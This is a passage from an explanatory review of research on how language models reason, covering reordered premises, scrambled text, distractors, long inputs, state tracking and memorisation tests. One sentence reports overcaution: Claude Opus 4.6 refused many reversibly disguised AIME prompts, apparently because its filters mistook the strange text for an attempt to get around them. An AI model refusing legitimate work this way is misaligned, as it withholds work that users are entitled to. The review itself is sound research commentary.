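The errors suggest that the models tried to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule did not apply yet, a model would often invent the fact it needed. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of its attempts when the rules were listed in proof order and 30% when they were listed in reverse. GPT-4-turbo also wrongly declared conclusions unprovable in up to 10.5% of cases. The models made these errors even though they wrote out a chain of thought.

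Chen and colleagues say that order affects people much less, but they did not test people on these problems. One of the psychology experiments they cite found no effect of order on simple "if P then Q" arguments, but it varied whether facts came before or after rules instead of shuffling a dozen rules. Changing the order can also reduce mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the models it tested less likely to commit fallacies common in people.

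### Reordered school problems

Chen and colleagues built a second test, R-GSM, from 220 GSM8K problems that each had at least five sentences. They left the last sentence in place, reordered the others with small edits for grammar, and checked by hand that the answer had not changed. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Model | Original order | New order | Right only in the original order | Right only in the new order |
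|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 problems | 1 problem |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. To help rewrite the problems, the team ran a program that tried different orders until one made a model fail, and they could use that order if it preserved the answer. This biases the results towards the most harmful orders. The paper also reports larger drops for only the problems each model had initially solved, which adds a separate selection bias. The logic test is not biased towards harmful orders, because its orders did not depend on the models' answers.

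In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home and spends half of the rest. He then triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He starts with 50 bills, gets home with 40 and has 20, or $400, after spending half. Tripling gives him $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The rewritten version mentions the loss last but says that it happened "while getting home". All four models got this version wrong. In the answer the paper prints, the model worked through the sentences in order, reached 300 five-dollar bills and subtracted the 10 lost bills at the end to get 290, a mistake a hasty human reader might also make.

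Some rewrites also made the wording less clear. In one problem, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, of which 12 are red, 2 fewer are green, three times as many are blue as green, and the rest are yellow. There are 10 green cars and 30 blue ones, which leaves 23 yellow. The rewrite mentions the yellow cars just before a sentence that begins "They have 3 times the number of blue cars", so "They", which originally meant the rink's owners, could now be read as the yellow cars. GPT-4-turbo treated the sentence as being about the number of yellow cars, left out the blue ones and answered 53.

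Chen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to models using numbers in the order they appear. Their counts support this best for GPT-4-turbo. In 45% of its errors it overlooked the order of events, and in another 15% it needed a quantity that the text had not yet given. For the other three models, these two categories account for only 39% to 48% of errors.

Some of the remaining errors do look similar, though. In one problem, Marcus must hand in his homework if his normal teacher comes (50%), gives the class no extension (60%) and rejects his excuse (80%), so the probability is 24%. When the sentence about a substitute teacher came later than in the original, GPT-4-turbo left out the 50% and answered 48%.

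### Scrambled words

Shuffling the words within a sentence is a more drastic change, because it can remove the information about who did what. Yet Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, found that it often did little harm. They tested Llama 2 and Flan-T5, older models from Meta and Google, on questions that require combining two facts, and supplied both facts and three worked examples in the prompt. Scrambling the words in both facts barely changed accuracy on QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

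They also used 112 questions from Bamboogle, few of which the models could already answer. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Facts given to the model | Llama-2-13B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 22 |
| Normal | 74 | 96 |
| Words scrambled | 63 | 77 |
| Names and dates in the answers garbled | 49 | 97 |
| Both changes | 10 | 59 |

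Scrambling caused losses of 11 and 19 points, which are not trivial, though Mehrafarin and colleagues call the effect minimal here too. Both models still did far better with scrambled facts than with none.

The models could have put the words back in order internally. When the researchers asked them only to restore the order, Llama 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%. This is evidence against internal reordering, but it isn't conclusive, because a reader can often get the gist of a jumbled sentence without being able to restore it exactly.

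A simpler explanation is that the answer stands out. If someone asks when an architect was born and the jumbled text contains only one date, that date is probably the answer. Garbling the names and dates as well removed this clue, and both models did much worse. Flan-T5 scored 95 with only the second fact, which usually contained the answer, so it did not need to combine the facts. Success on scrambled text can therefore mean that a question was answerable without the reasoning it was meant to test, but it doesn't show that the model would skip that reasoning when the text is intact.

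Newer models can also extract answers from scrambled reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled finished chains of thought instead of problems. When the words were shuffled across the whole chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 89.67% on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. The scrambled chains contained results from the original reasoning, so the model had much less left to work out.

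### Competition problems in disguise

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rearranged the text of the AIME 2024 problems in 13 ways that a reader can undo exactly. This table shows some of them applied to the phrase "Find two primes", with a dot for each space in the grids.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the words | primes two Find |
| Reverse the letters in each word | dniF owt semirp |
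| Alternate with the words of another problem ("Draw one circle") | Find Draw two one primes circle |
| Write across a grid, turning back at each end | Find· / p·owt / rimes |
| Write down and up the columns of a grid | Ftwim / i·ore / nd·ps |
| Add double negatives | Find not not two primes |
| Swap in opposites | Lose two primes (with a note that "lose" means "find") |

A fourteenth change leaves the problem intact but puts a large amount of other mathematics before it, which tests how models handle longer input rather than scrambled order.

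Golikov and colleagues argue for leaving the mathematics untouched. If a model fails after the numbers change, it may have made an arithmetic mistake, and if it fails on a harder problem, it may have reached the limit of its ability. Changes written by another language model can also introduce errors. The team instead made every change with fixed programs and checked that other programs could reverse it. The prompt explained the rule and told the model to restore the problem before solving it, so the model did not have to work out the rule itself.

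Accuracy fell by an average of only 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models did much worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell by 47% on average and Nemotron-7B by 55%, although both did well on the original problems. Qwen got nothing right when the letters of two problems alternated. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 41.7%, mostly because it refused to answer many of the prompts, which isn't evidence about whether it can reason. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the strange text as an attempt to get around them.

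They conclude that the open models' reasoning is too closely tied to ordinary formatting. But many of the failures seem to come from difficulty decoding the text rather than solving the problem. Gemini scored 98% when the text ran across a grid, so it could solve nearly all the problems, but it scored 65% on the same mathematics when the text ran down and up the columns. On another grid layout, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens, under a limit of 32,000, and got every problem wrong. It may often have reached the limit before starting the mathematics.

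Decoding could also harm later reasoning by filling the model's context with clutter. To test this, the researchers put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy fell for Claude and all five open models, but not for GPT-5.4 or Gemini. This suggests that earlier work can interfere with later work in some models, but the test cannot show how much of the loss on disguised problems came from interference and how much from faulty decoding. Comparing each model's restored problem with the original would help separate the two causes. If the restored text was right but the answer was wrong, the failure came after decoding.

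Leaving the mathematics unchanged also has a drawback. A model that restores the text recovers the original public problem word for word, so a high score does little to rule out recall.

### Order in newer models

Few experiments since 2025 have isolated the effect of order on reasoning models. The closest to Chen and colleagues' logic test is *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), which tested models on logical statements in the order a program generated them and on the same statements in random order. Order made a significant difference for every type of problem, but shuffling helped on one type. The paper suggests that placing related statements together could lead a model to settle on a wrong structure too early.

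In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of two people was ahead. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them all in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But the statements were already in random order before the reshuffle, so the reshuffling result does not show whether the models would have done better with the line described from front to back.

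Written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on shuffled descriptions of 4 to 1,024 people from 77.1% to 97.7% with low effort and 99.9% with high effort. The model could have achieved this without reconstructing the whole line, because the questions were always about the people at the two ends. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which places that person ahead of someone else, so a model could answer from that statement alone.

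Changing the word order within sentences still lowered the accuracy of some recent open models. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) moved phrases around in Hindi and Malayalam versions of GSM8K, since both languages allow fairly free word order. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 80.5% to 72.9% in Hindi and Qwen3-30B from 80.1% to 70.9%. The 512-token output limit may have cut off some of the extra working that unusual sentences required. Some of the reordered sentences may also be harder for Hindi speakers to follow.

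Training on shuffled problems can improve accuracy without making a model less sensitive to order. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), Llama-3-8B scored 62.9% with the premises in sequence and 61.8% with them shuffled after ordinary training on three logic benchmarks. Adding shuffled examples to the training raised these scores to 70.7% and 69.0%, so the small gap remained.

A model's internal activity may still vary with the order of the rules when its answers are correct in every order. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for results such as G(F(3)), which is −2. Each problem appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao then measured how distinctly the models' internal activity differed between orders, relative to how much it varied between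 problems in the same order. More accurate models tended to show clearer differences between orders, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. This does not show that tracking order makes a model accurate, because larger models may do both better. On three-step problems, the link became inconclusive once Tao allowed for model size.

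## Longer inputs and added distractions

Besides reordering a problem's text, a tester can add to it in several ways, each of which makes the problem harder for a different reason. The table shows four ways to lengthen the invented game between the Reds and the Blues.

| What the tester adds | Example | Does the answer change? | What the model now has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant padding | Timeouts, or a page from a novel | No | Find the lines that matter |
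| Misleading distractors | "Ana scored 12 points last week" | No | Reject a number that looks usable |
| More relevant items | Thirty more baskets | Yes | Read and add every one |
| More steps | Two players swap teams after each basket | Yes | Keep the team lists up to date throughout |

Many experiments mix these, as Hu and colleagues may have done when they compared longer basketball games with shorter ones.

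### How small errors add up

An NBA team makes about 57 baskets in a game, counting free throws. Suppose a model reads each basket correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and they never cancel out. The chance that it gets the team's total exactly right is

0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.56.

| Accuracy per basket | 3 baskets (the Reds) | 57 baskets (one NBA team) | 114 baskets (both NBA teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
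| 95% | 86% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 97% | 56% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 94% | 89% |

So a model that almost always gets the Reds' score right would get nearly half of real team totals wrong, even though it recalls nothing from training in either case. The result also depends on how its answers are graded. This model misreads about 0.6 baskets per team, so its total would typically be off by only a point or so.

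With real errors, more totals would be exactly right than the formula predicts, because a missed free throw and one counted twice cancel out, and errors may cluster in a few confusing games.

The formula assumes a constant error rate per basket, but the rate can also rise with the length of the input. GPT-4o got far more totals right when Hu and colleagues gave it ten plays at a time instead of a whole quarter. With a constant error rate, splitting up the game would not help, because 0.99⁵⁷ is the same however the 57 baskets are divided. Some of the gain may have come from the researchers adding up the pieces themselves, but the rest suggests that GPT-4o handled individual plays less reliably when the text contained more of them.

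### The same question in a longer text

To isolate the effect of length, a tester has to keep the question the same. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) does this with true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. In one, Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model has to say whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The researchers had GPT-4 expand each fact into a paragraph without adding information, then added padding to make versions of about 250 to 3,000 tokens.

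The five models, all from 2023, averaged 92% on the shortest versions and 68% on the longest. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The models therefore lost more than half their advantage over guessing, at lengths far below the maximum they could accept.

Levy and colleagues also varied the padding and its position. Accuracy fell even when the padding was only more copies of the same two key paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy in that case. Passages from books mostly lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from similar questions did, even though the researchers had expected the paragraphs from similar questions to be harder to ignore. Most models did better when the two key paragraphs were next to each other, and often best when both came at the end.

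With longer inputs, the models more often gave no answer, which counted as wrong, and they leaned towards answering "false", so some of the errors were not failures to combine the facts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about the same amount at every length, except for GPT-4, which benefited more on longer inputs.

The two tasks about people used randomly drawn names, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Longer inputs lowered accuracy even though the models had no memorized answers to recall.

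### Distractors that look relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose GSM-Symbolic experiment changed names and numbers, also made GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The name comes from the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

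Accuracy fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, the strongest model tested, and by more than 65 points for the small model Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause hardly helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding the statements.

However, a reader could reasonably take the added clause as a hint. School problems seldom include unneeded numbers, and people generally assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason. In another GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys supplies at prices described as current, and the solver must work out what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview wrongly applied the 10%, but the word "assuming" makes the percentage look like part of the calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test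 people, so we don't know how many would make the same mistakes.

These failures fit a learned habit of using every number in a word problem better than they fit recall of the answer, because a model that recited the original answer would pass. Such a habit is closer to recall of a method.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, the November 2025 paper that also deleted the questions from problems, tested whether distractors lower accuracy because of the numbers in them. It added unrelated sentences to GSM8K problems, from one sentence up to twice the number in the original problem.

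| Accuracy on GSM8K | Original | One added sentence, no number | One added sentence, with numbers | Twice as many added, no numbers | Twice as many added, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 66.3% | 48.3% |
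| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 12.0% |

Sentences with numbers did more harm to every model. Gemma-2-2B had the largest drop, 51.55 points, while o3 lost 3.5 points even when two-thirds of the sentences were irrelevant.

But the two sets of distractors also came from different sources. The sentences without numbers were 20 general facts about subjects such as history and physics, while those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems. Even without a number, a sentence about someone's monthly payments fits into a word problem much better than a fact about physics. A borrowed sentence such as "she gave away half of them" could even change the answer. The paper describes inspecting the general facts but not the borrowed sentences.

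The paper's own illustration is a fairer comparison. It adds either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint" to a problem about a man who renovates a house. A test built from such pairs would isolate the effect of the number much better.

In another example, o3 correctly worked out that Scotland has 44 unmanned ruined castles. It then used the added sentences to calculate the total cost of a payment plan and the number of paintball guns. The researchers suspected that o3 was recalling these results from memory, because they also appear as steps in the solutions to the problems that the sentences came from. But multiplying nine instalments by $250 gives the same number, so the match is weak evidence of recall. o3 may have treated the extra sentences as further questions.

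### Less checking after irrelevant text

Unrelated text also affects more recent reasoning models. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five of them on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems in four settings: alone, together with a second problem, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and as the second question in a chat. The table shows accuracy, with the change in the average length of the model's reasoning in brackets. In the two-problem setting, both figures are averages per problem.

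| Olympiad problems | Alone | Two problems at once | After Shakespeare | Second question in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 67.0% (−41%) | 80.3% (−14%) | 82.5% (−6%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 65.0% (−34%) | 70.8% (−21%) | 72.8% (+3%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 62.4% (−30%) | 67.8% (−43%) | 67.0% (−40%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% (−28%) | 64.0% (−51%) | 69.3% (−18%) |
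| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 52.8% (−39%) | 67.0% (−32%) | 71.0% (−19%) |

Rodionov and colleagues report losses of 9% to 15% for four of the models, which match the percentage-point drops when those models were given two problems at once. Gemma lost almost 20 points when given two problems. Adding only Shakespeare lowered the models' scores by between 2.5 and 9.8 points. A second problem is much more demanding than padding because the model has to solve it too.

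When Gemini answered graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA-Diamond as the second question in a chat, its reasoning shrank by 74%, the largest reduction, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was 66% shorter after Shakespeare text, and its accuracy fell by about 21 points. Shorter reasoning may leave out unnecessary checks in some cases and useful ones in others. On the olympiad problems, the losses after Shakespeare text were mostly on the medium and hard problems.

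Irrelevant text mostly shortened the reasoning that came after the model's first candidate answer. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, putting Shakespeare before the problem made the reasoning up to that answer 12% shorter and the reasoning after it 36% shorter. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of thought and had the model continue from there. It finished within 64 tokens 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, compared with 21% without the extra text. Both conditions used the same partial reasoning, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop.

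Making the models check their work recovered some of the loss. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning, Gemma rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare extract still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, close to its original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 69.3% with the extract removed, about 5 points below its original score.

Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text, after which its reasoning was almost as long on padded problems as on unpadded ones. Its MATH-500 score still fell by 2.3 points when a long extract from Shakespeare preceded the problems, compared with 3.1 points before this training.

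### Adding up thousands of items

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models combine information from nearly every line of a text, so they can't skip most of it as they could with filler such as Shakespeare. One part of the benchmark lists short items such as text messages, news summaries and film reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model has to judge each item, for instance whether a message is spam, and then answer a question about the whole list, such as which label is most common or how the pattern changed after a certain date.

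The table shows scores out of 100, including partial credit, from a revised version of the paper that covers newer models. The lengths are in thousands of tokens.

| Oolong, lists of short items | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

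Bertsch and colleagues found that the models had more trouble finding and combining the relevant items than judging each one, so accumulated small misjudgments were not the main cause of these declines. When they supplied the correct label for every item, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer lists.

The scoring accounts for some of the decline. When the answer is a number, a model that is off by *d* scores 0.75ᵈ, so the same percentage error lowers the score more when the true count is larger. Suppose a model is always 2% off. If the true count is 50, it misses by 1 and scores 0.75. In a list 16 times as long, the true count might be 800, so the model misses by 16 and scores 0.01.

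Many of the other failures were missing answers. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of the responses that Bertsch and colleagues examined, often because it began labelling every item and ran out of space for an answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because its reasoning exceeded the output limit. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5.2 scored lower overall mainly because it declined so many questions, although the ones it attempted may have been easier.

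An output limit can greatly reduce accuracy even on short problems. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, and the model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 52% with 256 and 93% with 1,024. A longer problem usually needs a longer answer, so a limit that is harmless for the original can cause failures on the longer version. Testers should therefore report how many responses were cut off.

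Oolong also includes a direct check for recall. Its second part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have published counts of the dice rolls and spells in each episode, so a model might have learned the answers. Bertsch and colleagues gave three models the episode numbers without the transcripts and asked 100 of the questions three times. The best single run got six right, and those answers looked like lucky guesses. Memorised statistics therefore can't explain much of Gemini 3 Pro's score on this part, which was 65 with the transcript of one episode and 54 with three.

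### Keeping track of changes

A model can count spam messages in any order. If players keep changing teams, however, it has to know the current teams before it can credit the next basket to a team. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026) compared this ability, called state tracking, with finding a fact in a long input. The paper calls the latter "recall", but "retrieval" is clearer because the task doesn't involve memory from training.

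One task is a shell game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The input is a long list of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up. Other tasks involve piles of coins, orders in a market and changes to computer code. The researchers generated the artificial tasks themselves and took the code changes from 2026, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

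The next table shows average state-tracking scores in standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths. The last row shows the scores of simple guessing strategies, such as answering that each pile still has its starting number of coins.

| State tracking | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
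| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| Guessing strategies | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Gemma's retrieval score fell only from 100% to 99.1% as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while its state tracking fell to the level of guessing. A model can therefore find almost any fact in a long text and still fail to work out the result of a long series of changes. At 512,000 tokens, even the strongest models in the study were often no better than guessing on the cups, coins and market tasks. Each task had only 50 problems, so small differences in score mean little.

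The conditions were also strict. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, and they allowed about 16,000 extra tokens for models that think before answering. One Qwen model wrote out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens after more than 800 of them. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens brought no general improvement. Each swap affects only one of the 100 tables, so a model could ignore about 99% of the swaps. Some of these failures therefore came from a wasteful method rather than an inability to follow a swap.

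Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, reduced the task to counting identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas, which a one-line program can do without error. They tested 205 models, without tools, on increasingly long rows and defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

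In the experiment, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a tenth of the model's capacity. For a model with a capacity of 50 items, meaning it counts 50 items correctly half the time, that is a span of 5 items. If each item carried the same small risk of error, the same model would be right 80% of the time at 16 items and 20% of the time at 116, a decline spread over 100 items. Something seems to break down at a certain length, and explaining why would require studying how models count internally.

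In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the text, and identical items have nothing to distinguish one place from another. On a task that involved tracking four objects as they swapped places, reasoning improved 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. Basketball plays are more like these objects because each has a time and a player's name, so the counting limits don't apply directly to box scores.

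Changing the symbol or the separator also affected the limit. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Neither change alters the answer or the method, so a harmless edit can cause a large drop in performance for reasons unrelated to recall.

### When length reveals something about recall

A fall in accuracy on longer inputs is weak evidence that a model was recalling memorised answers, because accuracy also falls when there is nothing to recall, as with random names or rows of a's. Padding doesn't prevent recall, since a model that had memorised the answer to an olympiad problem could still give it after an extract from Shakespeare.

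Lengthening problems is more informative when a test includes both published and new ones. Suppose a model solves 90% of the published problems and 80% of the new ones. If padding lowers both scores by 10 points, the drop gives no evidence about recall. If both scores fall to 70%, the model has lost its whole advantage on the published problems, perhaps because the padding stopped it from recognising them. If the published score stays at 90% while the new one falls to 70%, recall may have kept the published score from falling.

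Hu and colleagues came close to this design with their real and invented basketball games, but the invented ones were also worded differently. The two sets of problems would also need to be equally difficult. Padding reduced accuracy most on harder olympiad problems, so if the new problems were harder than the published ones, accuracy would fall more on the new ones even if the model had memorised neither set.

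## Evidence from controlling what the model has seen

Comparing published problems with new ones only works if the tester knows which ones the model has seen. For most models, only the developer can know that. For example, Huang and colleagues found o1-mini misapplying old methods in MATH-Perturb, but they could not check which of the problems OpenAI had trained it on. Olmo 3's training data are public, but a search can still miss a problem that has the same solution as a benchmark problem but different wording.

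Researchers can avoid this by training a model themselves on problems they choose, or by testing a model on problems created after it was trained.

### Teaching a model the test

Sun and colleagues trained models on test questions to see which edits would disguise the questions. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to test whether a model that memorises problems also learns to solve new ones.

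They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Suppose Zoe says that Max is a knave, and Max says that they are both knights. If Max were a knight, Zoe would be one too, but then she would be lying when she called him a knave, which a knight cannot do. So Max is a knave, and Zoe, who told the truth about him, is a knight.

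Now suppose Max says instead that exactly one of them is a knight. If he were a knave, Zoe would be telling the truth, so she would be the only knight. That would make Max's statement true, which is impossible for a knave. So this time Max is the knight and Zoe is the knave.

Xie and colleagues wrote a program that makes such changes automatically. It replaces all or part of a statement and ensures that the new puzzle has a different answer, so a memorised answer is always wrong. The program can also change only the presentation, by using unusual names, renaming the two roles or reordering the statements. Another version swaps the definitions so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

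The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on puzzles with two to eight people, using a separate copy of the model for each number of people. Most training sets had 1,000 puzzles, and the researchers trained Llama for 50 passes through its set and GPT-4o-mini for 5. They trained some copies on only the puzzles and their answers, and others on worked solutions as well. Without such training, no model tested except the reasoning model o1 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones.

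To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues defined a score:

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved in both versions) / all puzzles

Suppose a model solves 90 of the 100 puzzles it trained on, and still solves 50 of those 90 after the change. Its score is (90 − 50)/100 = 0.4, the fraction of puzzles it solves only in their original form. A model that solves nothing and a model that reasons perfectly both score 0, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

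Ordinary mistakes also raise the score. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and has an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, altered or not. It will solve the original and then fail the altered version in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, a score of 0.16. If the chance is *p*, the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. On eight-person training puzzles, Xie and colleagues found scores of about 0.5, which is too high for ordinary mistakes alone to explain if the two versions are equally hard.

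The altered puzzles were probably not much harder than the originals. Extra difficulty would also have affected puzzles that the models had not trained on, but when the researchers made the same changes to those, the models generally failed the altered versions of a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved.

Changes to the presentation reduced performance less than changes to the statements. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could understand a reworded puzzle. But the changes to the presentation left the solution the same, so a model that recognised the puzzle could also have recalled its answer.

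With the definitions swapped, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. The models had also been trained on hundreds of puzzles with honest knights. Either way, they had a general habit of treating knights as honest, so the score of 0.8 does not measure how many individual answers they had stored.

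### Memorising and learning together

As the models memorised more of their training puzzles, they also got better at new ones. These invented figures show how both can happen:

| Stage of training | Solved, out of 100 | Still solved after the change | Memorisation score | Share of solved puzzles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 10 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Late | 100 | 60 | 0.4 | 40% |

The score rises because the model now solves many more of the original puzzles, including some that it has only memorised. It also solves six times as many altered puzzles. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in Llama. Its memorisation score rose during training, while it failed the altered versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved.

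The clearest evidence of learning came from a larger training set of 10,000 eight-person puzzles. After training on the answers alone, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 2⁸ = 256. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model cannot have memorized more than a tiny fraction of them. Its accuracy also rose to about 90% on puzzles with four or five people, which the training set did not include.

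This weakens a common inference from contamination. Training on a benchmark inflates a model's score on it, but the model may also learn from those problems how to solve others.

Another experiment, by Xie and colleagues, is less convincing. They trained Llama on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that the model learned from the parts of each answer that remained correct. But they had made the answers wrong by reversing the roles of a random number of people, from one to everyone. If each number was equally likely, an average of three roles out of five were wrong, so any given role was more likely to be wrong than right. Part of the gain may have come from learning to name a role for every person, which the scoring required. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers to five-person puzzles were wrong, though it did when no more than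 half were.

The team also used text features, such as word counts and length, to predict which solved training puzzles a model would fail once they were changed. Given one three-person puzzle that the model then failed and one that it still solved, the method could tell them apart 63% of the time for GPT-4o-mini trained on answers and 79% of the time for the copy trained on worked solutions, compared with 50% for guessing. The text features therefore predicted better than chance, but imperfectly, whether a model had memorised a puzzle or reasoned about it.

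Memorisation in this experiment may differ from memorisation in ordinary training. The researchers trained Llama on each puzzle 50 times, in a set that contained only these puzzles, whereas a benchmark problem on the web may appear a few times among trillions of words. Both memorisation and the learning that came with it could be much weaker in that case. The researchers also controlled only the puzzles they added, and both models' earlier training data probably included others, since knights-and-knaves puzzles go back to at least the 1970s.

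### Unfinished problems and random rewards

Testers who cannot control a model's training can look for traces of it. The 2025 study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed unfinished MATH-500 problems also tested other models and used problems from the AIME competitions. The table shows how often each model completed a problem with its exact original wording.

| Given the first 60% | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
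|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5, released in 2024 before AIME 2025 took place, could not restore the missing text in any of that contest's problems, as we would expect if it had memorized the older problems. The test must remove enough of each problem, because short endings are sometimes predictable. When only the last 20% was missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama restored 3.

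A model's failure to restore a problem's text is weak evidence that it hasn't memorized the problem. Qwen3-14B, which is the Qwen3 base model after further training as an assistant, restored far fewer MATH-500 problems than the base model did. It may still have memorized many of the problems but learned to answer questions instead of continuing them.

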